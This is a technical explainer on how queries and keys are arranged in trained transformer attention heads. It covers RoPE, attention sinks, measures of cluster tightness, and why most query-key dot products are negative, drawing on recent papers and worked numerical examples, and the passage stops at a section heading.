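# How queries and keys are arranged in trained attention layers: clusters, separation and negative dot products

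## What queries, keys and attention sinks are

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Each layer updates these vectors, partly through attention, which adds information from other tokens to each token's vector. Units called attention heads determine how much information comes from each token. To do this, a head computes a query and a key for every token and compares queries with keys.

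Researchers who measured these vectors in trained models found that a head's queries cluster in one region and its keys in another. Most descriptions of attention suggest a different arrangement. The separation affects how a model handles inputs longer than its training texts and which stored keys an engineer can safely discard.

### One attention step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the form of attention that later language models build on. A head multiplies each token's vector $x$ by three learned matrices:

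$$q = xW_Q, \qquad k = xW_K, \qquad v = xW_V$$

Here $q$ is the query, $k$ the key and $v$ the value. The usual gloss is that the query describes what a token is looking for, the key what other tokens match it on, and the value what it passes on. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, the head takes the dot product (multiply the two vectors component by component and add up the results) and divides by the square root of $d$, the number of components. The result is the logit:

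$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax function then turns a query's logits into positive attention weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Take three tokens and two-dimensional vectors, and let the third token have the query (1, 2).

| Token | Key | Value | Dot product | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Weight |
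|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.318 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 8.34 | 0.644 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | −1 | −0.71 | 0.49 | 0.038 |

The output is 0.318 × (1, 0) + 0.644 × (0, 1) + 0.038 × (1, 1), or about (0.36, 0.68), which is mostly the second token's value. The third token has a negative logit but still gets some weight, because $e^s$ is positive for every finite $s$. The weights depend only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 10 from all three would change nothing, since the common factor $e^{-10}$ cancels from the fraction.

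### Heads, masks and the cache

Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads of 64 dimensions per layer. Qwen3-8B, a current open model, has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads, according to *TriAttention* (2026), a paper on saving memory during long outputs. Language models also apply a causal mask, which sets the logit of every later token to minus infinity. This makes the later tokens' weights zero, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

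A model that generates text needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step. Software stores them in a KV cache, which grows with each new token and can take up most of the memory used on long inputs. Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) converted T5-XXL, a Google text model, to use eight such groups. Time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score over seven tasks fell from 47.2 to 47.1. Most large language models now use the method (*HydraHead*, 2026). In Llama 3 8B, the model that Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined most closely in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, four query heads share each key head, so each set of keys must work with four sets of queries.

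### Length, angle and chance alignment

The norm of a vector, written $\|q\|$, is its length. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle $\alpha$ between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle, −1 if they point in opposite directions. A dot product combines both:

$$q \cdot k = \|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\alpha$$

In the example above, the first key is the longest of the three, with norm 2 against 1.41 for the second. The second key still has the largest dot product with the query, because its cosine with the query is 0.95 and the first key's is only 0.45. The sign of a dot product depends only on the angle between the two vectors.

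Random vectors point in similar directions fairly often in two dimensions, but almost never in many dimensions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows this by treating one of two random unit vectors as the north pole. Their cosine is then the other vector's coordinate along the polar axis. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no direction is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.09 for a head with 128 dimensions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution and puts over 99.7% of random pairs within three standard deviations of zero. For 128 dimensions, that means cosines between about −0.27 and 0.27. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) works out how the most extreme angles behave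 among many random vectors.

Similar reasoning explains why the logit is divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of $q$ and $k$ has mean 0 and variance $d$. Without the division, logits would grow with the width of the head and push softmax into a range where gradients nearly vanish.

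All of this assumes that the vectors are scattered evenly around the origin. Adding the same long vector to each of them makes them all point in nearly the same direction, regardless of the number of dimensions.

### Rotary position embedding

The dot product of a query and a key carries no direct information about how far apart the two tokens stand. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, supplies it. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed the method, and most current language models use it. (Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, is a recent exception: it has no position encoding at all, as Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe.)

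RoPE splits the $d$ channels of each query and key into $d/2$ pairs and treats every pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position $p$, it rotates the pair through the angle $\omega p$:

$$R(\omega p) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \omega p & -\sin \omega p \\ \sin \omega p & \cos \omega p \end{pmatrix}$$

Each pair rotates at its own speed. Pair $f$, counting from 0, turns at $\omega_f = \theta^{-2f/d}$ radians per token, where $d$ is the number of channels and $\theta$ is a constant, often 10,000. With $\theta = 10{,}000$ and $d = 128$, the fastest pair completes a full turn in about six tokens and the slowest in roughly 54,000.

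The angles depend on absolute positions, yet the logit depends only on the distance between the two tokens. For one pair of channels, with the query at position $m$ and the key at position $n$,

$$\big(R(\omega m)q\big)\cdot\big(R(\omega n)k\big) = q^{\top}R(\omega m)^{\top}R(\omega n)\,k = q^{\top}R\big(\omega(n-m)\big)\,k$$

The transpose of a rotation is the reverse rotation, so a turn through $\omega n$ and back through $\omega m$ leaves a turn through $\omega(n-m)$. Adding up all pairs gives the whole logit as a function of the distance $\Delta = m - n$:

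$$s(\Delta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_f \|q_f\|\,\|k_f\|\cos(\omega_f\Delta + \phi_f)$$

where $\phi_f$ is the angle between query and key in pair $f$ before any rotation. Suppose both are (1, 0) in some pair and $\omega$ is 0.5. At positions 5 and 3 the pair contributes cos 1 = 0.54 to the dot product, and at positions 105 and 103 it contributes 0.54 again. At positions 5 and 1 the contribution is cos 2 = −0.42. The same two vectors can thus raise a logit at one distance and lower it at another.

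Queries and keys are called pre-RoPE before this rotation and post-RoPE after it. The rotation changes their directions but not their norms, and it is never applied to values. Pre-RoPE vectors are better for studying what a head has learned about tokens, because they have not yet been rotated according to position, but softmax acts on the dot products of post-RoPE vectors. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) explains that the KV cache normally holds post-RoPE keys so that the software rotates each key only once.

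How models use the different speeds is less settled. Su, Lu and colleagues listed weaker dependence between distant tokens among RoPE's benefits. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) argues that this is unlikely to be the main reason RoPE works. Google's Gemma 7B uses the fastest pairs to build attention patterns based on position. It relies far more on the slowest pairs overall, and the paper suggests that these may carry meaning.

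### Attention sinks

In most heads of most trained language models, one token, usually the first, takes a large share of the attention whatever the text is about. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They tried to run models on endless text by keeping only recent tokens in the KV cache, but the models predicted text far worse as soon as the opening tokens dropped out. With only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book in the cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) of 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position at the start mattered far more than their content.

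Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight exceeded 0.3 on inputs of 64 tokens. They concede that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. By this count, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B had a sink on ordinary text, and 91% had one even on a random string of tokens. Qiu and colleagues, as cited by Rizwan and colleagues, measured a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention averaged over all layers, and 83% in one layer.

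*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, counts a token as a sink only if it receives a high attention weight and carries little information relevant to the task. Besides first tokens, the survey lists punctuation and other delimiters in language models, and background patches in image models.

The usual explanation is that softmax makes a query's weights add up to 1, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Many heads respond only to a specific kind of input, which is absent at most positions. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise puts its weight on the first token; a head in Llama 2 7B is active on computer code but dormant on ordinary prose. If such a head spread its weight over the text, it would mix irrelevant content into every token. Putting the weight on a token whose value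 vector is close to zero adds almost nothing, and Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first token becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that sinks keep tokens from blending too much as they pass through many layers.

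*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need a sink for one simple task, in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears and zero everywhere else. If the model puts substantial weight on ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero, it can keep its output near zero only if its value matrix shrinks those tokens to almost nothing, and then their content is missing when the model has to output the average. A single-layer softmax model with a small enough error must therefore put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. ReLU attention, which does not require weights to add up to 1, can solve the same task with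 no sink.

The task is artificial, and the theorem does not establish that every sink in a real model is a resting place for attention. But it is consistent with experiments on real training runs. When Gu and colleagues trained language models of up to 1 billion parameters with an unnormalised sigmoid in place of softmax, no sinks formed.

### Attention as a soft nearest-neighbour lookup

The words "query", "key" and "value" come from databases. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains attention as a soft version of a dictionary that returns the value whose key is closest to the query. In the soft version, every value contributes in proportion to how well its key matches. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) gives a statistical description in which the weights fall along a bell curve as the distance between query and key grows.

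The algebra behind this is sound under one condition. The squared distance between a query and a key is

$$\|q-k\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|k\|^2 - 2\,q\cdot k$$

The query's norm is the same for every key, so it cancels in softmax. If all keys also have the same norm, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) assumes in its derivation, the nearest key always has the largest dot product. If the keys' norms differ, a more distant key can have a larger dot product. Moving the second key of the worked example from (1, 1) to (3, 3) more than doubles its distance from the query (1, 2), but raises its dot product from 3 to 9.

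The lookup idea suggests that queries and keys share one cloud around the origin. Most pairs would be nearly orthogonal, as random vectors are in high dimensions, so their logits would be close to zero. Only matching pairs, where the query points toward the key, would have large positive dot products.

In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B, Wertheimer and colleagues found queries and keys in separate, tight clouds away from the origin, with a negative average dot product between them. These direct measurements contradict the idea that queries scatter in every direction. The attention sink is also hard to reconcile with that idea, because a single key cannot point toward all of the scattered queries.

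## How tightly queries and keys cluster

A query cloud or key cloud is tight if its vectors point in nearly the same direction. Researchers have measured this in several ways, and their figures are not directly comparable. The same cloud can score 0.72 on one measure and 0.85 on another. The figures below describe pre-RoPE vectors unless stated otherwise, because RoPE's rotation spreads a cloud out according to token position.

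### The measures

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be all the queries, or all the keys, that one head produces over a text. The mean pairwise cosine is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\bar c = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

Comparing every pair of vectors is slow on long texts. *KeyDiff* (Park, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a method for discarding cached keys, avoids this by scaling each vector to length 1 and averaging the results. The dot product of a scaled vector with this average is that vector's mean cosine with all the vectors.

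*TriAttention* uses the mean resultant length, a standard measure from the statistics of directions. It divides the length of the average vector by the average length:

$$R = \frac{\big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i\big\|}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x_i\|}$$

$R$ is 1 if all vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they cancel out. When all vectors have the same length and the text is long, $R^2$ equals the mean pairwise cosine.

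Two further measures come from the singular values of the matrix $X$ whose rows are the vectors. The first singular direction is the line through the origin that captures the most squared length. With singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, its share of the total is

$$r_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

and the stable rank is $1/r_1$. The stable rank is 1 if all vectors lie on one line through the origin, and equals the number of dimensions if their squared length is the same in every direction.

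The silhouette score compares two clouds. For each vector, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cloud and $b$ its average distance to the members of the other cloud. Its score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the average over all vectors is near 0 when the clouds coincide and near 1 when they are compact and far apart. It therefore depends on the gap between the clouds as well as on how tight each one is.

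### A worked example

Suppose a head has 128 dimensions and its queries have a mean vector of length 9. Each channel varies independently around this mean with a standard deviation of 0.5. Although 0.5 is small compared with 9, the variation across all 128 channels adds 128 × 0.25 = 32 to the average squared length. The mean contributes 81, for a total of 113.

The mean direction then accounts for (81 + 0.25)/113, or 0.72, of the squared length. Two different queries have an average dot product of 81, so their cosine is also about 81/113 = 0.72. A typical query has length $\sqrt{113}$, or 10.6, which gives a mean resultant length of 9/10.6 = 0.85.

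The next table compares this cloud with two others centred on the origin. The first, a needle, has a standard deviation of 9 along one axis and 0.5 along the other 127. The second, a ball, has a standard deviation of 0.5 along every axis.

| Shape | Mean cosine | Mean resultant length | First-direction share | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud away from the origin | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
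| Needle through the origin | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| Ball around the origin | 0 | 0 | 0.008 | 128 |

Silhouette scores are harder to interpret in high dimensions. Two vectors from the first cloud are typically 8 apart. If a second cloud of the same shape has its mean at a right angle to the first cloud's mean, vectors from different clouds are typically 15 apart. The score is then only 0.47, even though the clouds do not overlap.

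### One direction holds most of the squared length

Wertheimer and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They recorded each query and key just before its rotation, without changing the models. Averaged over layers and heads, the cosines within the query clouds and within the key clouds were close to 1 in all three models.

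In Llama 3, the first singular direction accounted for over 75% of the vectors' squared length on average, with individual heads ranging from about half to nearly all. If the vectors were scattered evenly in 128 dimensions, it would account for under 1%.

Wertheimer and colleagues call this share "variance", but they measure it from the origin, whereas ordinary variance is measured from the mean. In the worked example, the first direction holds 72% of the squared length about the origin, but once the mean is subtracted, no direction holds more than 1/128 of what is left. A high share about the origin therefore mostly measures how far the mean lies from the origin compared with the spread around it.

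It can also come from a needle, as the table shows. Wertheimer and colleagues address this with the pairwise cosines. In a needle through the origin, half the vectors point one way and half the other, so the cosines average zero. The measured cosines are close to 1, so the researchers conclude that each cloud is compact and displaced from the origin.

The argument rules out a needle-shaped cloud that passes through the origin, but not one that starts near the origin and points away from it. Vectors with the same direction and lengths from 1 to 20 have a mean cosine and a mean resultant length of 1, because neither measure depends on the vectors' lengths. Ruling out the second shape requires checking the lengths themselves or using a measure based on distance. Wertheimer and colleagues plotted two-dimensional projections of 16 randomly chosen key heads of Llama 3 with their queries, and of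 eight query-key pairs from each of the other two models, and saw compact clusters away from the origin. These plots are some evidence against the second shape, but a two-dimensional projection can hide much of the structure of a 128-dimensional cloud, which is why the researchers turned to singular values.

### Whole heads or frequency bands

*TriAttention* reports even tighter clusters in Qwen3-8B. The mean resultant length was between 0.977 and 0.980 on mathematics, code and chat, and about 90% of heads were above 0.95. A table in the paper's appendix gives different figures for the same model, with 84.7% of heads above 0.95 and 90.8% above 0.90. The paper does not explain why the two figures for the 0.95 threshold differ.

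It is also unclear from the paper whether the $R$ values of 0.977 to 0.980 were calculated on full query vectors or on individual frequency bands, the pairs of channels that RoPE rotates together. The main text defines $R$ on a head's full query vector, but the appendix adds that in practice the calculation runs separately for each band. The paper's plots of the clouds show only the dominant bands, usually the two with the largest product of average query length and average key length.

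This matters because bands tend to look tighter than whole heads. Write $R_f$ for the mean resultant length in band $f$ and $m_f$ for the average length of the vectors in that band. Then

$$R^2 \le \frac{\sum_f m_f^2 R_f^2}{\sum_f m_f^2}$$

so the value for the whole head can never exceed this weighted average of the bands, and it usually falls below it. In the worked example the whole head has $R = 0.85$. If the mean of length 9 lies entirely in one band, that band has $R_f = 0.998$, while the other 63 bands have no preferred direction at all. If the mean is spread evenly over all 64 bands, each has $R_f = 0.90$. A value near 0.98 in the dominant bands would thus be compatible with a much looser cloud overall.

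### The results on one scale

For vectors of equal length, the first direction's share of the squared length is at least $R^2$, where $R$ is the mean resultant length, and the mean cosine cannot exceed that share. If *TriAttention*'s values describe whole heads, the share is typically at least 95% in Qwen3-8B, while in Llama 3 it averages somewhere above 75%. A share of 75% limits $R$ to at most 0.87, so the cosines "close to 1" that Wertheimer and colleagues report in Llama 3 are probably nearer to the worked example's 0.72 than to 0.99, unless the average share is well above 75%. The two papers' results could differ because of the models, the treatment of bands, or both.

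*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a third set of measurements, covering some of the same models. It studied heads that attend to a fixed distance, such as always to the previous token, which produces a diagonal stripe, or slash, in a plot of the attention weights. A head counted as slash-dominant if tokens gave on average at least 10% of their attention to the token at some fixed distance, and the study looked at distances from 0 to 4. The table shows first-direction shares for the strongest of these heads, up to three per distance, and for the input vectors from which the heads compute their queries and keys.

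| Model | Queries | Keys | Input vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.88–0.98 | 0.76–0.86 | 0.24–0.39 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.78–0.92 | 0.73–0.99 | 0.23–0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81–0.99 | 0.59–1.00 | 0.17–0.46 |

The inputs are far less concentrated than the queries and keys, so they do not fully explain why a head's queries and keys cluster so tightly. The table also shows that queries and keys in the same head can differ in how tightly they cluster. In one Qwen2.5 head, the share is 0.99 for the queries and only 0.70 for the keys.

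Cheng and colleagues found that queries and keys come close to a single direction only in slash-dominant heads, and that other heads use many more dimensions. This seems to conflict with Wertheimer and colleagues, who describe tight clouds as the general rule. Much of the conflict arises because Cheng and colleagues count the singular directions needed to cover 95% of the squared length, and a cloud that is tight by its cosines can still have a high count. The cloud in the worked example needs 106 of its 128 dimensions to reach 95%, because the 28% of its squared length outside the main direction is spread thinly over all the others. However, Cheng and colleagues also report that the first direction has a smaller share of the squared length outside the slash-dominant heads, so heads do differ in tightness.

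### Stability across texts

Tightness ranged only from 0.977 to 0.980 across three kinds of text, which suggests that it depends more on the model than on the input. This result alone does not show that the mean direction stays the same across texts, because two clusters can be equally tight and point in different directions.

*TriAttention* provides a more practical test. The method computes each head's mean query in advance from sample text and uses it to decide which cached keys to keep. If the mean query varied a lot between kinds of text, the wrong sample would lead to bad choices. With samples of mathematical reasoning, Qwen3-8B solved 42.1% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 32.9% on the 2025 exam. With samples of code, it solved 44.2% and 29.2%. In a separate comparison on the 2024 problems, the raw HTML of Google's homepage worked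 about as well as chat transcripts (46.2% against 46.7%), and 50,000 tokens of sample text worked about as well as 960,000.

Each exam has only 30 problems, and the model tried each one eight times, so a gap of three points is about one problem. The test is still sensitive to the mean query, since removing the part of the score that depends on it lowered accuracy on the 2024 problems from 42.1% to 18.8%.

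Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 500 prompts of 6,000 random tokens each. Most slash-dominant heads kept more than half the strength of their pattern, and in many the pattern became stronger. One Llama 3 head gave the previous token 33% of its attention on ordinary documents and 75% on random tokens. The experiment measured attention weights and not the clouds directly, but the results fit the researchers' explanation that the queries and keys in these heads are nearly the same for every token, which leaves RoPE to determine where attention goes.

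The direction also persists as a model writes. *OpenAttention* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for reading only a small part of the KV cache, computed the leading direction of the queries before Llama 3.1 8B began its answer and compared it with the queries the model produced while answering. The median absolute cosine was 0.82, close to the cosine of about 0.85 between a typical query and the mean in the worked example. The two numbers are only roughly comparable, because *OpenAttention* uses one set of directions for all the query heads that share a key head, which gives a looser fit, and because an absolute cosine doesn't show whether the queries lie mostly on one side of the origin or extend along a line in both directions from it.

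Before rotation, text length has little effect on how queries and keys cluster. In Llama 3, Wertheimer and colleagues found that silhouette scores stayed steady up to the training length and that separation improved slightly beyond it. After rotation, the clusters spread out as the text gets longer.

### What remains after subtracting the mean

If every query and every key were exactly equal to its mean, a head could not tell one token from another by content. Any such distinction has to come from the residuals, the differences between the individual vectors and the mean. Write each query as $q = \mu_q + r_q$ and each key as $k = \mu_k + r_k$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $r$ the residual. Leaving rotation aside, the dot product has four parts:

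$$q \cdot k = \mu_q\cdot\mu_k + r_q\cdot\mu_k + \mu_q\cdot r_k + r_q\cdot r_k$$

The first two parts are the same for every key, so they cancel in softmax. Without rotation, the mean key therefore has no effect on the attention weights, whatever its length. The third part depends on the key but not on the individual query, so it favors some keys for all queries. Only the fourth part depends on both the individual query and the individual key.

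*TriAttention*'s norm-based score accounts for residuals, and *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the same split. It assumes without measurement that every key is a shared vector plus a residual that averages zero and is perpendicular to the shared vector.

The size of the residuals limits how selective a head can be. In the worked example, a typical residual has length $\sqrt{32}$, or 5.7, which is more than half the length of the mean. If a query residual and a key residual point in the same direction, their dot product is 32. Dividing by $\sqrt{128}$ gives a logit advantage of 2.8 over a key with an unrelated residual, or about 17 times the attention weight. If both clouds instead had a mean resultant length of 0.98, with vectors as long as before, the squared length of a typical residual would drop to about 4.5. A perfect match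 would then add only 0.4 to the logit, or 1.5 times the weight. A head with such tight clouds can hardly select by content unless its vectors are much longer. This is consistent with the slash-dominant heads, which attend by position and keep doing so when the tokens are random.

Residuals in real heads are also less random than in the example. In one slash-dominant head of Llama 3, the first direction holds 76% of the keys' squared length, and Cheng and colleagues needed 26 directions to cover 95%. If the remaining 24% were spread evenly over the other 127 dimensions, covering 95% would take 102 directions. The keys in this head therefore differ mainly along a few dozen directions, although what those directions represent can't be determined from the count.

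Park and colleagues provide evidence that key residuals matter for attention. They found that keys with a low average cosine similarity to the other keys tend to receive more attention, regardless of the query. The third part of the dot product would produce this effect if those keys differ from the mean key in the direction of the mean query. Their main illustration covers only two heads of Llama 3.2 3B and the first 64 tokens of one document. The unusual keys also include attention sinks, so part of the finding was already known.

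They also tested the idea by discarding the keys most similar to the mean key. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, Llama models with a cache limited to 8,000 tokens scored within 0.04% of the same models with a full cache. With a limit of 6,000 tokens, the loss was at most 1.5%. The test was fairly mild, because these limits removed only about 23% and 33% of the cache on average. It also concerns keys that are useful to queries in general, so it doesn't show how much of a head's attention depends on matches between individual queries and keys.

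## Why most query-key dot products are negative

In several models where they have been measured, queries and keys form tight clouds that lie apart from each other, and the average dot product between a query and a key is negative. If the two clouds lay in the same place, away from the origin, that average would be large and positive. How much the sign matters depends on softmax and on whether the model uses RoPE.

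### Where the two clouds lie

In the three models that Wertheimer and colleagues examined, the cosine between a head's queries and its keys, averaged over heads and layers, was negative but small. The typical angle between a query and a key is therefore somewhat more than 90 degrees and far less than 180. If the queries and keys formed two clouds on directly opposite sides of the origin, the cosine would be near −1.

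Nearly every dot product can be negative even when the average cosine between queries and keys is only slightly negative, provided the clouds are tight. In the earlier worked example, the mean query has length 9. Suppose the keys form a cloud of the same shape, with a mean key also of length 9. If the cosine between the two means is −0.2, the average dot product is 81 × (−0.2) = −16.2. Individual dot products have a standard deviation of about 7, so 99% of them are negative, although the average cosine over individual pairs is only −0.14.

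This helps reconcile Wertheimer and colleagues' small cosines with stronger claims in other papers. Park and colleagues describe logits as "almost always negative" and found a negative cosine between the mean query and the mean key in every head they examined. In *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing*, Mazaré, Szilvasy and colleagues (2025) examined one head in layer 17 of a Llama 3 model. Its queries and keys lay on opposite sides of the origin in a two-dimensional projection, and almost all their dot products were negative. The exceptions mainly involved the first key, which is the attention sink, and the most recent keys, whose dot products tended to be higher.

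Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Filters*, describe the arrangement in terms of a single direction per head. They collected queries from Llama 3.1 8B and computed their singular directions. In every head they tested, the queries had a nonzero average along the first direction, and their average along the other directions was close to zero. Let $u$ be the first direction, pointing toward the queries. The mean query is then approximately $\kappa u$, where $\kappa$ is a positive number, and its dot product with any key $k$ is

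$$\mu_q \cdot k \approx \kappa\,(u \cdot k)$$

Keys on the opposite side of the origin along $u$ therefore have negative dot products with the mean query. Godey and colleagues found that the keys lie on that side in "a vast majority of heads" of trained causal language models.

An earlier study by Godey and others, which *Q-Filters* summarises, found that the dot product of the mean query and the mean key was positive in some heads and negative in others. Park and colleagues therefore overgeneralise when they list the negative cosine as a property of all attention heads in decoder-based transformers, the family that includes most language models.

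### Why search methods miss the keys

Engineers found the same gap while trying to speed up attention. On long inputs, most of a query's weight often goes to a small share of the keys, so a program could save time by finding those keys without computing every dot product. Vector search engines already work similarly, grouping stored vectors in advance and comparing a new query only with the most promising groups.

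Such methods usually assume that queries resemble the stored vectors. *RetrievalAttention* (2024) points out that this holds in ordinary vector databases, where one model produces both, but not in attention, where queries and keys come from different weight matrices. According to *MagicPIG* (Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2024), which cites *RetrievalAttention*, a standard index has to read over 30% of the keys to find those with the largest dot products.

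Mazaré and colleagues divided the keys of their Llama 3 head into 1,024 clusters by direction and assigned each query to the nearest cluster. An even split would put about 0.1% of the queries in each cluster, but some clusters received up to 10%. If the queries all point away from most of the keys, the few clusters that extend toward the queries will be nearest to many of them, even if those clusters don't hold the keys that matter. They therefore trained a separate classifier to predict which clusters receive most of a query's attention. On Llama 3.1 8B with inputs of 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, their method typically reduced the stored keys and values that the model had to read by a factor of 20.

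These failures show that queries and keys have different distributions, but they do not by themselves show that the dot products are negative, because two sets of vectors can be far apart and still lie on the same side of the origin. *MagicPIG* provides more direct evidence because its search depends on angles.

*MagicPIG* draws random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane a vector falls on. Ten planes, for example, give each vector a ten-digit binary code. It repeats this with many independent sets of planes and samples a key if its code matches the query's in at least two sets. If the angle between the query and the key is $\alpha$ radians, a random plane leaves them on the same side with probability $1 - \alpha/\pi$. The next table applies the paper's formula to one of its settings, 150 sets of ten planes.

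| Cosine between query and key | Same side of one plane | Chance of sampling the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 74% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| −0.2 | 0.44 | 0.07% |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.0003% |

When Chen and colleagues ran the method on unmodified keys, it sampled fewer than 0.1% of them. On inputs of 16,000 tokens, accuracy dropped almost to zero in tests of retrieving a fact from a long text, and to 65% in a test of finding the most frequent words. They fixed this by subtracting the average key from every key before computing the codes. A query's average dot product with the centred keys is zero, so its codes match those of far more keys.

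Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to queries and keys lying in narrow cones with "nearly opposite orientations", but the table shows that a cosine of −0.2 is enough to bring the chance below 0.1% at this setting. The cosines between −0.9 and −0.8 in their paper are between the sink key and the average key, not between queries and keys. The paper's sampling results are therefore compatible with the small negative cosines that Wertheimer and colleagues measured.

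*vAttention* (Desai, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that *MagicPIG* performed poorly even with centring, in tests where the model read the context with full attention and used *MagicPIG* only for the question and the answer.

### Moving every key by the same vector

Subtracting the average key changed which keys *MagicPIG* could find, but it would not have changed the original model's attention weights. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) relied on the same fact to plot a head's queries and keys together. It covered the language models BERT and GPT-2 and the image model ViT, none of which uses RoPE. In some plots the queries and keys formed separate groups, which made them hard to compare, so Yeh and colleagues moved all of a head's keys by the same vector to give both groups the same centre.

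The earlier split into means and residuals already showed that the mean key drops out of the attention weights. The same holds for any vector $c$ added to every key:

$$q \cdot (k_j + c) = q \cdot k_j + q \cdot c$$

The extra term $q \cdot c$ is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. It can differ between queries without affecting the attention weights, because the softmax is computed separately for each query.

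The first worked example had the query (1, 2) and three keys. Adding $c = (0, -2)$ to each key lowers every dot product by 4:

| Token | Original key | Dot product | Moved key | New dot product | Weight before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, −2) | −2 | 0.318 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 3 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.644 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | 0.038 |

All three dot products are now negative, but the head behaves exactly as before. The second token still receives 64% of the attention, although its key is now more than 90 degrees from the query.

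In a model without RoPE, the negative average therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of origin for the keys, and so does the gap between the clouds. In the example with 128 dimensions, shifting the key cloud onto the query cloud would change the average dot product from −16.2 to 81 and close the gap without changing any attention weights. The silhouette score would drop to about zero. The distances between keys and the differences between their logits would stay the same.

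After such a move, some heads look much more like the nearest-neighbour lookup described earlier. In the BERT heads where queries and keys overlapped most, Yeh and colleagues found that tokens mostly attended to themselves and to other copies of the same word. A head may therefore be matching similar tokens even if its raw query and key vectors form separate clouds.

Some models add a fixed vector, called a bias term, to every query or key. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) proves that the key bias has no effect on attention. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) shows that weight matrices can reproduce the effect of bias terms if the input vectors contain a constant component. A model without bias terms can therefore still move its whole cloud of queries or keys away from the origin.

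Wertheimer and colleagues say that softmax's shift invariance makes their arrangement, with a negative baseline and matching pairs at right angles, equivalent to the usual one, with a baseline of zero and positive matches. This follows from the algebra. They later say that the same property "induces" queries and keys to gather in opposing clouds, but softmax gives the same output with either baseline. Shift invariance therefore can't explain why training would favor one over the other.

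If nothing favored either sign, we would expect the average query-key dot product to be positive in about half of heads and negative in the other half. It is negative in the vast majority of heads, which suggests that something favors the negative sign. This could be a key that does not move with the rest, such as the sink key, the effect of RoPE, or the way the query and key clouds develop during training.

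### Moving every query

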